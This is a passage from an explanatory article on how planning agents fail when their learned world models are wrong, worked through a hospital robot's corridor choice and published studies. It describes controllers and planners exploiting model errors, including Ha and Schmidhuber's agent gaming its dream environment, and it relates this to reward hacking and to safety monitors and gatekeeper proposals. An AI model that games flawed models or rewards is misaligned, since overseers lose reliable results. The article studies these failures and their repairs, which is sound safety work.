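The hospital robot takes corridor A because its world model gives a 1% chance of delaying a stretcher there. Suppose the true chance is 10%. A delay still scores as 600 seconds, so the real costs are:

true cost of A = 40 + 0.10 × 600 = 100

true cost of B = 70

The model estimated that route A would take 46 seconds on average. It ranked the routes in the wrong order, so each trip takes an average of 30 seconds longer than it should. The error changes the decision because the true chance is above the break-even point of 5%, while the model's estimate is below it. If the true chance were 4%, A would take 64 seconds on average, and the robot would be right to choose it even though the model's estimate was too low by a factor of four.

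The model's 1% could be wrong for any of four reasons:

- The model predicts one second at a time, and small errors add up over the trip.
- Staff recorded the training data at night, when there are few stretchers about.
- The planner compares thousands of plans and picks one that looks safe only because the model is wrong about it.
- Other robots receive the same forecast, take corridor A as well and crowd it.

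### Small errors over many steps

If the true chance of delaying a stretcher is 0.26% in each of the 40 seconds, the chance for the whole trip is about 10%. A model that estimates 0.025% per second gets 1% for the trip. An error of less than a quarter of a percentage point per second is therefore enough to send the robot the wrong way.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, gives an upper limit on how much such errors can matter. Lobel and Parr restate and improve it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). The lemma compares the total reward a policy earns in the model with what it earns in reality. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is the discount factor. A policy can therefore earn at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

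Let δ be the share of the probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, in the worst case. If the model predicts the rewards correctly, the classical lemma is:

error in a policy's predicted value ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, this gives:

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Classical bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

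At 0.99 the classical bound guarantees almost nothing. (Many textbooks measure the one-step error as 2δ. Anyone who plugs 0.01 into their version gets half these classical bounds, 0.45 and 49.5.)

The classical bound is so loose because it adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, reaching an impossible 200% after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model and reality still share, which is at least 0.99 to the power of the number of steps, or about 37% after 100 steps. Nobody can improve on their bound without further assumptions, because in some cases the error is as large as the bound allows. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step for ever, but its model gives a 1% chance at each step that it will break down for good. The model then predicts a value of about 50, when the true value is 100.

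The lemma covers a single policy. An agent that picks the best policy in its model can fall short of the best policy in reality by up to twice the lemma's bound, which is about 1.7 out of a possible 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 99.5 out of a possible 100 at 0.99. So even the improved bound allows nearly any loss when a planner looks far ahead.

These are worst cases, and errors often build up more slowly in practice. When Alrasheed and colleagues lengthened their planner's rollouts from 5 steps to 30, success rose, even though errors could grow over more steps.

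### Situations the recordings leave out

The δ in the lemma is the model's largest error in any state, and engineers rarely know its value. Training reduces the average error on recorded trips. Suppose the chance of delaying a stretcher is 0.9% at night and 10% by day, and staff made 99% of the recordings at night. The average across the recordings is about 1%, so a model that receives no information about the time of day will predict about 1%. It will also do well in a test on further recordings from the same collection, since nearly all of those were made at night too.

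*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube and put it somewhere else. In failed attempts, the gripper missed the cube, but the world model, LeWorldModel, had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. This was probably because the training recordings contained few missed grasps, though Sommer and Schilling did not test this.

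A gap in a model's data does harm only if the agent gets into a situation the data doesn't cover. Planning makes this more likely because the planner favors actions that score well in the model. For example, if the model predicts that a grasp will always work, however badly aimed, then badly aimed grasps will score well too.

### Searching for the model's mistakes

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write a plan's predicted cost as its real cost plus an error. Suppose the hospital robot compares 100 plans that would all really cost 70 seconds, and the model's errors average zero, with a typical size of 10 seconds. The forecasts are unbiased, but the plan with the lowest forecast will on average look as though it costs about 45 seconds. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. For independent errors that follow a bell curve, the underestimate grows roughly as:

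σ × √(2 ln N)

Here σ is the typical error and N is the number of plans. This barely affects a robot that compares two corridors, but Jia and colleagues' planner scored 9,000 candidates for each plan. The cross-entropy method may also do worse than the formula predicts, because it draws each new sample around the best-scoring plans from the previous round and so moves towards plans that the model scores too highly.

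In the best-known case, from 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to play a shooting game inside a learned model of the game. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These moves did not have those effects in the actual game. They were easier to find because the controller received the model's full internal state.

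The controller that scored 2,086 in the dream and only 193 in the game had no reason to learn to dodge, because the monsters in its dream never fired, whatever it did. The gap between its scores is therefore weaker evidence of exploitation than it seems. Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the dream more random. Raising the randomness setting from 0.1 to 1.15 lowered the score in the dream to 918 but raised the score in the game to 1,092. At 1.3 the dream was too hard to learn from, and the score in the game dropped to 753.

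### Why some rankings will be reversed

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper published in May, defines exploitation as a reversal like the one in the hospital. A learned model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

in reality, value of π > value of π′

in the model, value of π′ > value of π

In the hospital, π takes corridor B and π′ takes corridor A. The paper proves that, over a large enough set of policies, a model either ranks all the policies correctly or reverses at least one pair, except in trivial cases where all policies are equally good. A set is large enough if it contains some policy and every slight variation in its probabilities, such as taking corridor A 50% of the time, 50.1% of the time and so on. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem.

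To see why, go back to a true chance of 4%, where the model has the two corridors in the right order. Now let the robot also choose whether to slow down at doorways, which adds 10 seconds:

| Policy | Cost in the model | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, normal speed | 46 | 64 |
| A, slowing at doorways | 56 | 74 |
| B, normal speed | 70 | 70 |

The model ranks the slow trip through A above the normal trip through B, but in reality the slow trip is worse. The model exaggerates the advantage of A, so its trade-off between A and slowing down is also wrong. The proof applies this idea to every policy. For each policy, some small change in its probabilities improves the value fastest. If that change differs between the model and reality, another change raises the value in one and lowers it in the other. The only way to avoid this is for the best change to be the same in both at every policy, and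 the paper proves that the model's ranking of policies is then identical to the real one. A model learned from data will almost never meet this condition.

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that the planner will choose the worse policy of the two or that the loss will be large. In the table, for example, A at normal speed comes first in both columns, so a planner that picks the top-ranked policy makes no mistake.

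Exploitation resembles reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a faulty goal. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way as exploitation, except that the two rankings use different reward functions and the same forecasts. Suppose the hospital robot correctly predicts a 10% chance of a delay, but its designers have mistakenly scored a delay as 60 seconds. It calculates 40 + 0.10 × 60 = 46 and takes A, just as it did with the faulty forecast. The paper proves that a wrong reward can reproduce any case of exploitation in this way, but wrong forecasts can't reproduce every case of reward hacking. If the designers reward the robot for choosing A regardless of what happens next, a wrong reward can change the ranking, but no forecasting error can.

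Skalse and colleagues proved that for almost any finite list of policies, there is an imperfect reward that never reverses the true ranking of any two. The same conditions do not guarantee an imperfect world model with this property. Engineers can tell a faulty reward from a faulty world model by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If a robot predicts delays on 1% of trips and they happen on 10%, the world model is wrong.

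The paper does offer a weaker guarantee. Suppose only large reversals matter, where one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model. None can occur as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than:

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a one-step error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this "safe horizon" is 11 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to stay below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps here. Because of the square root, planning twice as far ahead requires cutting the error to about a quarter, and a horizon of 100 steps requires an error of about 0.0001.

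"Safe" overstates this guarantee, because a planner will act on even a tiny predicted advantage, and the lemma then only limits the real loss to 2ε, or two points in this example. However, the formula covers the worst case and can be very conservative. In the paper's two exploitable examples, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allowed for 8.79 and 8.52. The theory also assumes a finite number of states and actions, which excludes most robot arms. Engineers can't simply shorten the horizon until it is safe, because a planner that looks only a few steps ahead often fails to reach distant goals.

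### Plans that work only in the model

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often a search ends in a plan that works only in the model. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when the agent carries it out. The term comes from image recognition, where an adversarial example is an image optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels it.

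One study let a planner search for 30 rounds with the cross-entropy method and ran its current plan in the simulator after each round. In one task, an agent had to get through a door into the next room, with DINO-WM as its world model. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling throughout. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

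Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. In the two tasks they checked, the predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones little better than chance.

The failures in the two-room task were traced to a mistake in the published training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model therefore underestimated how far each action would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%, but fine-tuning on the original positions barely helped.

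An agent can fail because its world model scores plans wrongly or because its planner misses a good plan. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach using only that model's scores, and search error as the remaining failures. Nobody can try every planner, so Jia and colleagues took tasks with a known solution and had the model score that solution. They attributed a failure to the search if the known solution scored better than everything the planner had tried, and to the model's scoring otherwise.

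In Push-T, the block-pushing task, the search caused 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM. In Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, the scoring caused all 67 failures. Making the search four times as large raised the number of Push-T tasks solved from 62 to 70 out of 96, but on Meta-World the number went from 45 to 43 out of 112. The Meta-World score worked well when the researchers applied it to real outcomes, so the problem was in the predictions.

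Jia and colleagues also blamed the search for 19 of 25 failures in a two-room task similar to the one Tian and colleagues used. This is consistent with the model overrating some plans, because a planner can settle on one of those and also miss a good plan that the model would have scored even higher.

Changing only the world model can change why a planner fails. Jia and colleagues stored the numbers in DINO-WM's predictor with less precision, as engineers often do to fit a model onto a robot's computer. On the Push-T task, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at six bits and 100% at three. More searching may therefore stop helping after a company compresses its world model.

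### Three repairs and their measured effects

Sommer and Schilling corrected the world model itself. They fine-tuned it on recordings of what happened when they ran their planner, including the missed grasps, and then retrained the planner. Success on the cube task rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel, which removed about a third of the failures, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, another latent model, which removed about half. They found far fewer imaginary grasps afterwards but say the method doesn't eliminate exploitation of the model's errors.

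This repair requires the agent to fail first. That is fine in a simulator, but a hospital cannot delay a few hundred stretchers to improve a forecast. The repair also works better for some errors than others. If the model wrongly gave corridor A a 10% chance of a delay when the truth was 1%, the robot would always take B and never collect the recordings of A that could correct the estimate.

Tian and colleagues left the world model alone and changed the score. Their "round-trip check" uses a small extra network that looks at two successive predicted states and estimates the total movement that must have taken the agent from one to the other. If a plan orders moves that add up to four metres but the predicted states look like those of a robot that moved two, the plan gets a penalty. The check adds at most 3.1% to the planning time. These are some of the results without replanning, including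 some for MPPI, a planner that also samples action sequences, and JEPA-WM, another latent model:

| World model, task and planner | Solved problems lost by the final plan | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, two rooms, cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| JEPA-WM, two rooms, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, cube, cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T, cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
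| DINO-WM, maze, cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helps most where the planner was losing the most problems, and it can do harm where the planner was already sound, so engineers should run the round-by-round test first, which takes about 50 problems. The check did better than penalising plans on which several versions of the predictor disagreed, a method that reached 61% on the first task. The check was less necessary when the agent could replan. The standard settings for the two-room task stop each search after 10 rounds and let the agent plan a second time, and with them success was 88% without the check and 89% with it.

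The third repair is to stop optimising plans against the model and use it only to choose among sensible ones. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The original planner adjusted each plan up to 90 times to reduce the robot's predicted distance from the goal. The first 10 adjustments also reduced the actual distance, but after that only the predicted distance kept falling.

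Liu and colleagues took eight plans at a time and measured how often the model picked the one that actually worked best. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The model was right 12% of the time when all eight plans came from long searches, and 22% of the time when they came from a network trained to propose actions like those in the recordings. The model could therefore judge ordinary plans to some extent, but not plans that a search had optimised against it.

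Using the model to choose among the network's proposals raised success in the maze from 68% to 79%. Adding five small adjustments to each proposal before the choice raised it to 89%, with about a twenty-sixth of the original computation. Carrying out a single proposal without using the model succeeded only 45% of the time, so the model clearly helped. But in a cube-moving task, the single proposal succeeded every time, so the model could not improve the success rate.

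A model can also be too inaccurate to identify which plan will work. On new Meta-World tasks, Jia and colleagues used DINO-WM to choose among 30 recorded action sequences from similar situations. In 95% of the tasks, at least one of the 30 would have worked, but the model's choice succeeded only 50% of the time, compared with 45% for a random choice. Averaging the 30 sequences without the model solved 127 of 168 tasks (76%), but only 13 without information about where the robot's hand should end up. Averaging also failed badly in the two-room task, because recorded paths go through the door at different times.

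### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also be wrong because people or machines react to it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts are also performative because drivers avoid roads forecast to be busy.

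A world model allows for the effects of its own agent's actions, but it may not allow for everyone else who uses the same forecast. Suppose the hospital's ten robots share one model, and each robot using corridor A adds 1 percentage point to every robot's chance of delaying a stretcher there. The engineers tested a single robot, so the model predicts 1% and all ten robots take A. The chance rises to 10%, and each trip counts as 100 seconds. After retraining on these trips, the model predicts 10%, so all ten switch to B. If a few test runs through the now-empty corridor A bring the estimate back down to 1%, they all switch back.

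Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles down if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the outcomes. The robots break the second condition, because changing the forecast from 4.9% to 5.1% moves all ten at once.

If five robots used each corridor, the chance in A would be 5%, both routes would take the same time on average, and a forecast of 5% would be correct. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged. A stable model does not necessarily lead to the best outcome. With five robots in each corridor, the average trip takes 70 seconds, the same as if they all took B, but with only two or three in A it would take 66.4 seconds. Retraining will not find that arrangement if each robot takes the route with the shorter predicted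 trip time.

Aiming for accurate forecasts can even make matters worse. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that chance is 70%, plus 0.2 points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is exactly right, because it raises the chance to 75%. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the chance is then only 77%. The exaggeration makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. Similarly, a bank that trained its model to minimise this error could improve the model's score by driving risky borrowers into default.

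Checking forecasts against outcomes may not reveal that a forecast helped cause the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data, yet whose predictions no practical test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Suppose a bank charges higher interest rates to borrowers it rates as risky. Its records would show that those borrowers did default. To find out whether the higher rates caused some of those defaults, the bank would have to offer similar borrowers a lower rate and see how many repaid.

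## Checks between a prediction and an action

The hospital robot took the wrong corridor because its only model estimated the chance of delaying a stretcher at 1% when the true chance was 10%. Comparing that estimate with other models' predictions might have revealed the error. Engineers can train a group of models, called an ensemble, for the same task. They start each network from different random parameters and often train it on a different sample of the recordings. The models' predictions end up close together in situations the recordings cover well, but spread out in other situations because each model extrapolates differently. A wide spread is therefore a warning that the predictions may be unreliable.

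### Using the average or the worst case

Suppose five models put the chance of a delay in corridor A at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 14%. The planner could use the average, which is 4%, or the most pessimistic estimate:

cost of A, average = 40 + 0.04 × 600 = 64

cost of A, most pessimistic model = 40 + 0.14 × 600 = 124

cost of B = 70

With the average the robot takes A, and with the pessimistic estimate it takes B.

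If the five models are equally likely to be right, taking B wastes an average of 6 seconds per trip. It wastes 24 seconds if the true chance is 1% and saves 54 if the chance is 14%. A hospital may accept that average delay to protect against the worse case. Pessimism also offsets the optimizer's curse. When a planner picks the best of many options, even the average of the models' estimates is probably too low for the option it picks.

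A planner can compromise by adding some multiple of the spread to the average. The standard deviation of the five estimates is about 5 percentage points, so adding a fifth of it brings the estimate to 5%, the break-even point. In this case, the route depends on which multiple the designers choose.

A robot that heeds the worst estimate in an ensemble will reject more harmless routes as the ensemble grows, and might never leave the pharmacy. If each model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless route, at least one of five models will flag it 23% of the time, and at least one of fifty will flag it 92% of the time.

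Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share. If staff made nearly all the recordings at night, all five models could wrongly estimate the chance at about 1%, and their agreement would make the estimate look reliable.

### Caution in a driving planner

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, describe a planner for simulated cars that faces the same trade-off. Ten times a second it simulates 270 manoeuvres, each lasting 1.6 seconds, and scores them:

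score = predicted reward + estimated value of what follows − 50 × predicted collision probability

The planner averages five estimates of the later value, so its caution comes from the collision penalty and not from disagreement between models.

Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so the collision predictor could have learned from recordings alone to treat braking as a sign of a coming collision, much as a glucose model may predict that insulin raises blood sugar. Qu and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises the predictor whenever changing a plan to brake harder raises its predicted risk.

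Each version of the system drove each of 76 routes three times. A trip ended early if the car was stuck for 90 seconds.

| Version | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Trips that ended stuck | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision penalty | 20.6 | 31.7 | 7.0% | 96.5% |
| With penalty | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.8% | 97.8% |
| Plus 500,000 steps of learning from its own driving | 10.8 | 20.7 | 11.0% | 94.4% |
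| Plus 1,000,000 steps | 8.8 | 20.6 | 6.6% | 96.7% |
| Retrained with more pedestrian encounters | 5.5 | 16.0 | 11.0% | 95.0% |

The penalty had no visible drawback at first. In the third row, the car hit fewer things but got stuck more than twice as often. With more practice, it got stuck less often without hitting more things, so a better model can reduce how often caution leaves the car stuck. The last version was the safest and again got stuck in 11% of trips, but it still hit a pedestrian about every 18 km in the benchmark's dense traffic.

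The predictor gave little warning of the collisions that remained. The final system had 68 collisions while moving. In the last 1.6 seconds before impact, the predicted chance of a collision passed 50% in only 4% of those with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. On recordings of other drivers' crashes in its training data, the predicted chance was above 50% in at least 95% of cases from one second before impact. The planner had already rejected the plans that looked dangerous, so most of the remaining collisions were probably ones the model could not predict. Its estimates were still usually higher before a collision than in ordinary driving, so a much lower alarm threshold might catch more collisions.

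A driving policy can be careful without an explicit penalty. Qu and colleagues trained a DreamerV3 policy on the same recordings, and it hit pedestrians only 1.1 times per 100 km and got stuck about as often, without searching. All the trips on these routes were simulated, and the simulator gave the car an overhead view of the traffic that a real car would have to reconstruct from its sensors.

### Proving that a plan is safe

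Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers can miss serious failures. They propose that developers supply a mathematical guarantee, built from three parts:

- a world model, which has to cover every effect of the AI system that matters for safety
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in mathematical terms
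- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

For the hospital robot, the specification might allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of delaying a stretcher on any trip. The verifier would have to prove that the robot stays within this limit in every situation the world model allows, including those nobody has tried. Finding such a proof can take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so an untrusted AI system could search for the proof.

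The guarantee depends on the quality of the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues grade from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator is only at level 1, and most of the learned models robots plan with fit that description. Level 3 requires experts to audit a complete model of causes and effects, and level 4 requires a proof that the model follows from the laws of physics.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list the things a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the proof would have to cover all of them. This avoids false precision, but caution again limits what the agent can do. If a nurse might step out of any doorway at any moment, a verifier may be able to approve only a very low speed.

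A proof about a model applies to a real hospital only if the model describes that hospital accurately. For example, a verifier could correctly prove that a hospital robot almost never delays a stretcher in a model built from night-time recordings, but the proof would be useless during the day. Some critics go further and argue that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the guarantee can take model error into account. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality with a probability of at least:

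(1 − ε)ⁿ

Here n is the number of steps. If ε is 0.1% per second, a 40-second trip is safe with a probability of at least 96%. The proof therefore no longer guarantees safety, and allows up to a 4% chance of failure. Someone also has to estimate ε, using data that may have the same gaps as the model's data.

Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This may hold for deliberate takeovers, but it doesn't help with accidents like the hospital robot's, which happen because the robot's model is poor. Even a capable system may need to predict only what matters to its own plan, while a safety proof has to cover every effect that matters to anyone else.

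The third reply is the strongest. Every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, but a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can dispute them and software can check them during use. In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, monitors check whether the conditions assumed in the proof still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over with a shorter list of essential safety rules.

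Such a monitor could help in the hospital. Suppose the model predicts one stretcher an hour in corridor A, but the robot's camera records six. If stretchers arrive independently, the chance of that under the model is less than 0.1%, so the robot could switch to corridor B before getting in anyone's way. But a monitor can only check what its sensors detect, and it offers less protection if someone deliberately corrupts the data it shares with the model.

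### A limit on the risk under many theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) don't rely on a single world model. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One of the theories is correct, and although nobody knows which, the true risk of an action can't be higher than the committee's highest estimate. Judging the action by that estimate is the pessimistic rule from the five-model example.

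Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them. For each proposed action, they pick the theory τ with the highest value of:

P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ)

The first factor is the theory's plausibility given the data, and the second is the risk it predicts. An agent rejects the action if the chosen theory's risk is above a set limit. If the four milder hospital models are equally plausible, the 14% model determines the estimate as long as its plausibility is above about 3.4%. Below that, a 2% model determines it. A far-fetched theory therefore cannot block every action, which removes much of the drawback of a large ensemble.

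Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the true risk is no higher than the chosen theory's estimate. They do not say how many observations are enough. If all five hospital models start out equally plausible, 15 trips through corridor A without a delay are enough for the chosen model to be one that puts the chance of delay at 2%. The robot then takes A, with a predicted time of 52 seconds. But if the true chance of delay is 14%, the robot still has about a 10% chance of completing 15 trips without one by luck. Bengio and colleagues therefore say their limits hold only with some probability, and tighter limits are generally less likely to hold.

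The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. Suppose the true chance is 5.5%, which none of the five models gives. As the robot makes more trips, the 2% models gain probability because they fit the record better than the others. The robot settles on A, which actually averages 73 seconds, and more data make it more confident in the wrong choice. A cautious robot that avoids A from the start gathers no such evidence, so it has to learn from others' recordings.

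Calculating exactly how plausible every theory is takes too much computation, so a real system would have to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work the question of where reliable data on harm would come from.

### What the UK programme has built so far

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this line of research with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions. The programme aimed to create a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such a gatekeeper.

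In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training its own AI models to building tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. It will focus on cybersecurity first and finish at the end of 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because programmers can describe a program far more completely than they can describe a hospital. Ammann points to an earlier US project in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with a crew. This is good evidence that proofs can protect software, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove how a robot's actions will affect the people around it.

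Ammann expects AI to do much of the work of finding proofs, leaving people to audit the specifications and assumptions. If so, the objection about the world model becomes more important as proofs get easier to find, because the model becomes the part most likely to be wrong.

### Looking again and keeping a way back

Replanning is a much cheaper check, and most planners already do it. Suppose the true chance of a delay in corridor A is 10%, and the robot can see halfway along whether a stretcher is coming. In half of these cases it notices in time, turns round and takes B, for a total of 110 seconds. In the other half it causes the delay, for a total of 640 seconds:

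cost of A with replanning = 0.90 × 40 + 0.05 × 110 + 0.05 × 640 = 73.5

Without replanning, A would take 100 seconds. One look along the corridor removes almost all of the extra time compared with B, even though the model is as wrong as before. Replanning works when the error shows up in the robot's observations in time to respond. It fails if a sensor hides the error, as the biased thermometer did, or if the first action has already done the damage.

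An agent can allow for errors in its predictions by preferring reversible actions. Suppose a software agent needs to free up disk space and can either delete an old folder or spend five minutes moving it to an archive. Its model predicts a 1% chance that somebody still needs the folder, and rebuilding the contents would take ten hours. Deleting the folder would therefore lose six minutes on average, slightly more than archiving takes. If the true chance is 10%, the average loss rises to an hour, while archiving still takes five minutes plus an occasional retrieval. Archiving is the better choice in both cases, so the agent doesn't need as accurate a forecast.

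An agent's judgment that an action is reversible is itself a prediction. The agent may delete a folder because its model wrongly predicts that a backup exists. Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. A hospital robot that stops in a corridor whenever it is unsure may block a stretcher or delay a patient's medicine.

### Asking a person to approve the plan

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe a range of authority that people can give an agent, from only making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. They propose widening an agent's authority only where there is evidence that it stays within its limits, that someone can detect its failures and that it can recover safely. They call this "justified delegation" and present it as a rule of thumb. They also warn that having a takeover button does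 not prove that a person is in control.

Approval works best for slow decisions with large consequences, and a ward manager can approve the choice of corridor. Qu and colleagues' planner makes ten decisions a second, which is too fast for anyone to approve each one, but people can set limits for those decisions in advance.

The manager also needs good evidence, and a single simulated video of the trip may not provide it, even if the model is right. A smooth video makes the plan look safe but shows almost nothing about its risk. With a 14% chance of a delay, 86% of such videos would show a clear corridor. The manager would have to watch 20 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one delay, and 299 if the chance of a delay were 1%.

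If the model is wrong, watching more videos doesn't help, because they all come from the same model. The visual plausibility trap does most harm here, because the approver cannot tell from the screen which parts the model has learned well and which it has made up. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that simulations may make uncertain forecasts look more precise to military and political leaders than they are.

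A better approval screen would show the manager the range of estimates (1% to 14%), a simulation of the worst plausible outcome, and a note that nearly all the recordings come from night shifts. Someone who knows the hospital might reject the plan because of that note alone. The manager's main advantage over the software is knowledge that the model lacks, and a polished video doesn't prompt the manager to use it.

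### Is the simulation good enough for this decision?

All of these checks work better if someone has already established that the model suits the decision. Zhang and colleagues argue that this calls for a new kind of oversight. Rules for language models have mostly dealt with what a system generates, and rules for agents with what it may do. They say oversight of world models must also cover the validity of the learned environment, because its errors pass to every system trained in it and every certificate that relies on it.

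Their example is a car that learns to drive in a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. The car learns to drive too fast, but it passes if its developers test it in the same model. Suppose the model gives a wet road a friction coefficient of 0.7 when the true value is 0.4. A car travelling at 72 km/h needs 29 metres to stop in the model and 51 metres in reality. If it learns to brake 35 metres from a stopped lorry, it will hit a real lorry at about 40 km/h but pass every simulated test, so running more of those tests would only add to the false confidence.

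Real tests can reveal the error, but rare accidents take a very long time to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues say that after a million miles without the test driver intervening, a car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even that estimate is generous, because a car that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and it would take three million miles to bring that chance down to 5%. The result would also hold only while conditions stayed the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to automated cars. Developers therefore have good reasons to simulate, so they need to know when a simulation is good enough.

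Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Older video benchmarks such as VBench measure picture quality and smoothness, not whether the scene obeys physical laws. Newer ones test physical common sense or how useful a model is for training robots, but a model can score well on them and still reason poorly about physics. Until better methods exist, Zhang and colleagues want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field tests. They also want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions, since a vendor could pick ones that suit its product.

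Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which published the brief, has received money from Nvidia and Google, which both build world models. That is a reason to be somewhat careful with the brief's view that strict regulation would be premature. It is less reason to doubt the benchmark finding, which is inconvenient for anyone selling these models.

### Rules that other fields already use

Regulators and engineers have been deciding for years when to trust a simulation. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices. Under this standard, a manufacturer first states the question the simulation has to answer. The manufacturer then assesses how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the dependence and the possible harm, the more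 evidence the manufacturer needs that the simulation is accurate.

Under such a rule, the hospital could use a rough model to choose which corridor the robot tries first, with a staff member walking beside it. The hospital would need far stronger evidence before letting the model replace the trial.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles accept simulated tests if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible for that purpose, partly by comparing it with physical tests. NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Engineers had used a tool to assess the damage from a piece of insulating foam, but the tool had been tested only on pieces hundreds of times smaller, so nobody had shown that it was valid for a piece that large.

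These rules answer the question Zhang and colleagues raise, because they tie trust to a particular use. They work less well for learned models, because engineers cannot work out from the equations where such a model stops applying. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on simulation for medical devices covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes purely data-driven ones.

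Most of the evidence for a learned model has to come from comparing its predictions with reality, and each comparison supports only the conditions it covers. Zhang and colleagues therefore want monitoring and incident reports to continue after deployment, so that failures can improve the standards. This is harder with models that keep learning, because every update can change predictions that testers have already checked.

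## How goals and moral limits enter a plan

Suppose the hospital robot's forecasts are right, and the chance of delaying a stretcher in corridor A is 1%. The robot takes A because its total is 46 seconds and B's is 70. But corridor A also runs past a ward, and at night the robot wakes a patient on 5% of its trips. An accurate model could predict this, but the planner adds up only travel time and stretcher delays, so waking a patient doesn't affect its choice. To make the robot take B at night, the designers would have to count each waking as more than 480 seconds, because 0.05 × 480 equals the 24 seconds that A saves.

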